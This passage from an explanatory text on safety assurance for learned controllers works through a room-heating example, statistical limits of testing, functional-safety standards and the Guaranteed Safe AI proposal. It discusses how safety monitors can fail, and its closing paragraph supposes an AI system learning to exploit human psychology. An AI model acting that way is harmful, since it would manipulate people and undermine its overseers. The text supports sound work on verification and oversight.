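Suppose the thermometer drifts until it reads 0.3 degrees too low. When the room is really at 1.8 degrees, the controller receives a reading of 1.5, allows an input of 0.9, and the room reaches 2.22. The thermometer then shows 1.92, so the calculated error is 0.12 instead of the true 0.15. An offset of b degrees shifts the calculated error by only a tenth of b, because it affects both temperatures in the formula. Engineers need a second thermometer to find this fault.

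A frozen thermometer is easier to detect but more dangerous. If it always shows −1.5, the rule u = −0.8x applies 1.2 units of heating at every step. The calculated error is immediately −0.75, so the monitor correctly hands over to the backup. But if the backup uses the same rule and the same thermometer, it heats the room towards 7.5 degrees above its target. Switching the heating off would be safe, because the sunlit room would settle at 1.5 degrees above the target. The right backup therefore depends on which part has failed.

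### A sequence for the assessor

An assessor can examine a safety claim in this order:

1. Write down the exact limit that the controller is supposed to respect.
2. Establish whether the claim is worst-case, probabilistic or an average.
3. List every assumption behind it.
4. Find the evidence for each assumption.
5. Check that the deployed code solves the problem in the theorem.

Suppose the engineers say that the controller for the room without books is "proven safe". When the assessor asks for the exact limit, the engineers answer that the air temperature at the thermometer stays within two degrees of the target at every reading. That guarantee doesn't cover the corner by the window or the ten minutes between readings.

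The claim is worst-case, since it covers every error within W. A probabilistic claim would need a probability and a period, such as 99 per cent per step or per year. An average claim, such as a limit on expected cost, would permit rare but large violations. A controller's method gives a first indication of what its engineers can claim. In Schoellig and colleagues' overview of methods, linear models with bounded coefficients can support robust constraint satisfaction. Gaussian processes can support "worst-case safety from confidence regions", but that claim is only as certain as the confidence region.

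If the safety claim is probabilistic, the assessor should also ask for the final probability after all deductions. Nobody can calculate the penalty in Srinivasan and colleagues' theorem exactly without knowing the distribution of errors in operation, so a 90 per cent target in the settings file does not guarantee a probability of 90 per cent.

The room's claim depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | Does it hold? |
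|---|---|---|
| The physical model's error is at most 0.2 | A year of records with a largest error of 0.16, all from before the tenant moved the books | No |
| The thermometer is accurate | A comparison with a second thermometer last week | Yes |
| The heater responds without delay | A test at full power last week, timing the first rise in temperature | Yes |
| A safe plan exists at the start | The start-up log | Yes |
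| An input is always ready in time | Solve times, and a test with the solver stopped | Yes |

The dates in the second column matter as much as the numbers. The year of records was collected before the room changed, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

To check the code, the assessor can run it on a case with a known answer. With the room at 1.8 degrees and a learned model that always favours heating, the correct input is 0.36. If the code contains the indexing mistake in Aswani and colleagues' printed formula, it returns 0.76. The result is also above 0.36 if somebody has softened the physical limits to stop the solver from failing, a change that is easy to make and forget. The assessor should compare A, B, K, W, the units and the length of a time step with those in the proof, and repeat the test after every software update.

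In this example the code returns 0.36 and passes. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this room. To restore the claim with the old physical model, the engineers would have to raise W to 0.55, the largest error the new equation can produce within the limits. At 1.5 degrees, the check would then allow an input of only 0.2. If they also refit the physical model, a bound of 0.25 is enough and the check allows 0.7. Raising W alone is quicker, but refitting recovers most of the lost performance.

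### What tests can show

If a controller violates its limit in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller completes 300 runs with no violations, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its violation rate is 0.99 per cent, or about 3/n, where n is the number of runs. A single violation raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If each run lasts a day, a rate of 1 per cent means three or four violations a year, which may be acceptable for heating a room but not for a robot working beside people. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation.

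Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure.

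All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs took place over ten days, 30 a day, and whether a violation occurs depends only on that day's weather. All the runs on one day then have the same result, so there are only ten independent observations, and the upper limit is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The pushing recordings in Or's study have a similar problem, because many of them come from the same demonstrations.

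Untested conditions can matter even more. If the engineers never tested during heatwaves, which make up 5 per cent of days, the violation rate on those days could be anything, and the overall rate could be almost 6 per cent. The controller itself can also change conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the million miles would then no longer count as evidence.

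Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose the engineers change the software after each violation and start the test again, but every version still fails in 1 per cent of runs. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 clean runs, so after ten versions there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one has passed. An assessor should therefore ask about the failed series as well.

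Engineers can sometimes justify claiming a much lower failure rate by combining components. If a policy proposes a dangerous input in one run in 100, and a filter misses one in 1,000 of those inputs, a dangerous input gets through in one run in 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this kind of calculation, which is valid only if the failures are independent. They aren't independent if the policy and the filter rely on the same thermometer, because drift in its readings can make both fail at once.

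### What the standards ask for

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a switch that stops a machine when somebody opens its guard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, notes that established standards for such systems don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Its reasoning favours a separate physical model. Engineers can show that a model meets safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects the important quantities, but this is hard without one. The report also warns that continued learning undermines verification, because the behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested. In a two-model design, this problem affects the verification of performance but not of the safety check, as long as the check stays fixed.

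The detailed advice also appears in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes a supervisor that keeps the system inside an invariant set, and a backup that is either a controller built without AI or a power cut-off. It explains that fixed limits on the controller's output are usually unsuitable for systems with inertia, and that a monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still reach a safe state. It advises engineers to collect data in operation and consider intervening when the assumptions behind the safety claim no longer hold. Its statistical advice includes testing rare but serious events more often than they occur, which is sensible, but the violation rate in such a test is not the rate in normal use.

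ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. The 2024 edition was still current in August 2026, and its successor will be a series called TS 22440. According to DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so an assessor can't yet certify a controller against the finished series.

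ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), whose 2021 edition was still active in June 2026, applies the idea of the Simplex architecture to complex aircraft functions that engineers can't certify by ordinary means. The committee wrote it mainly for drones. F3269 calls this approach *run-time assurance*, the trusted controller a *recovery function*, and the part that decides when to switch controllers a *safety monitor*. Engineers can update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is useful when that function is a learned controller.

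*ASTM F3269*, a paper by working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind this edition, which was then still a draft. The supervising components need the level of assurance that the complex function's task demands. An input manager checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor uses them. This check could catch the room's drifting thermometer if there were a second one to compare it with. Every operating point also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the engineers must add it or prohibit operation.

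This rule is useful well beyond aircraft, but following the architecture doesn't show that the switching threshold is set correctly. A room controller could have every component in F3269 and still use an error bound from before the tenant moved the books, so the assessor has to examine the evidence for W.

### A proposal to extend the approach to AI in general

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which would apply a similar structure to AI systems far beyond machines and buildings. It needs a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violation. In the room example, these correspond to the physical model with W, the two-degree limit, and the safety check. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves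 the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. One of the proposal's co-authors replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model needn't be exact, as long as its ranges contain what happens, and that monitoring and a trusted backup can deal with anomalies. The room example supports this reply, since a bound of 0.2 degrees is useful even without a model of sunshine. But the room's engineers know which quantity to bound and can measure the error every ten minutes. A commenter on the reply asks how anyone would construct such a bound for human psychology, which an AI system might learn to exploit. The objection is much stronger there, because nobody has an equivalent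 of the room's equation to start from.
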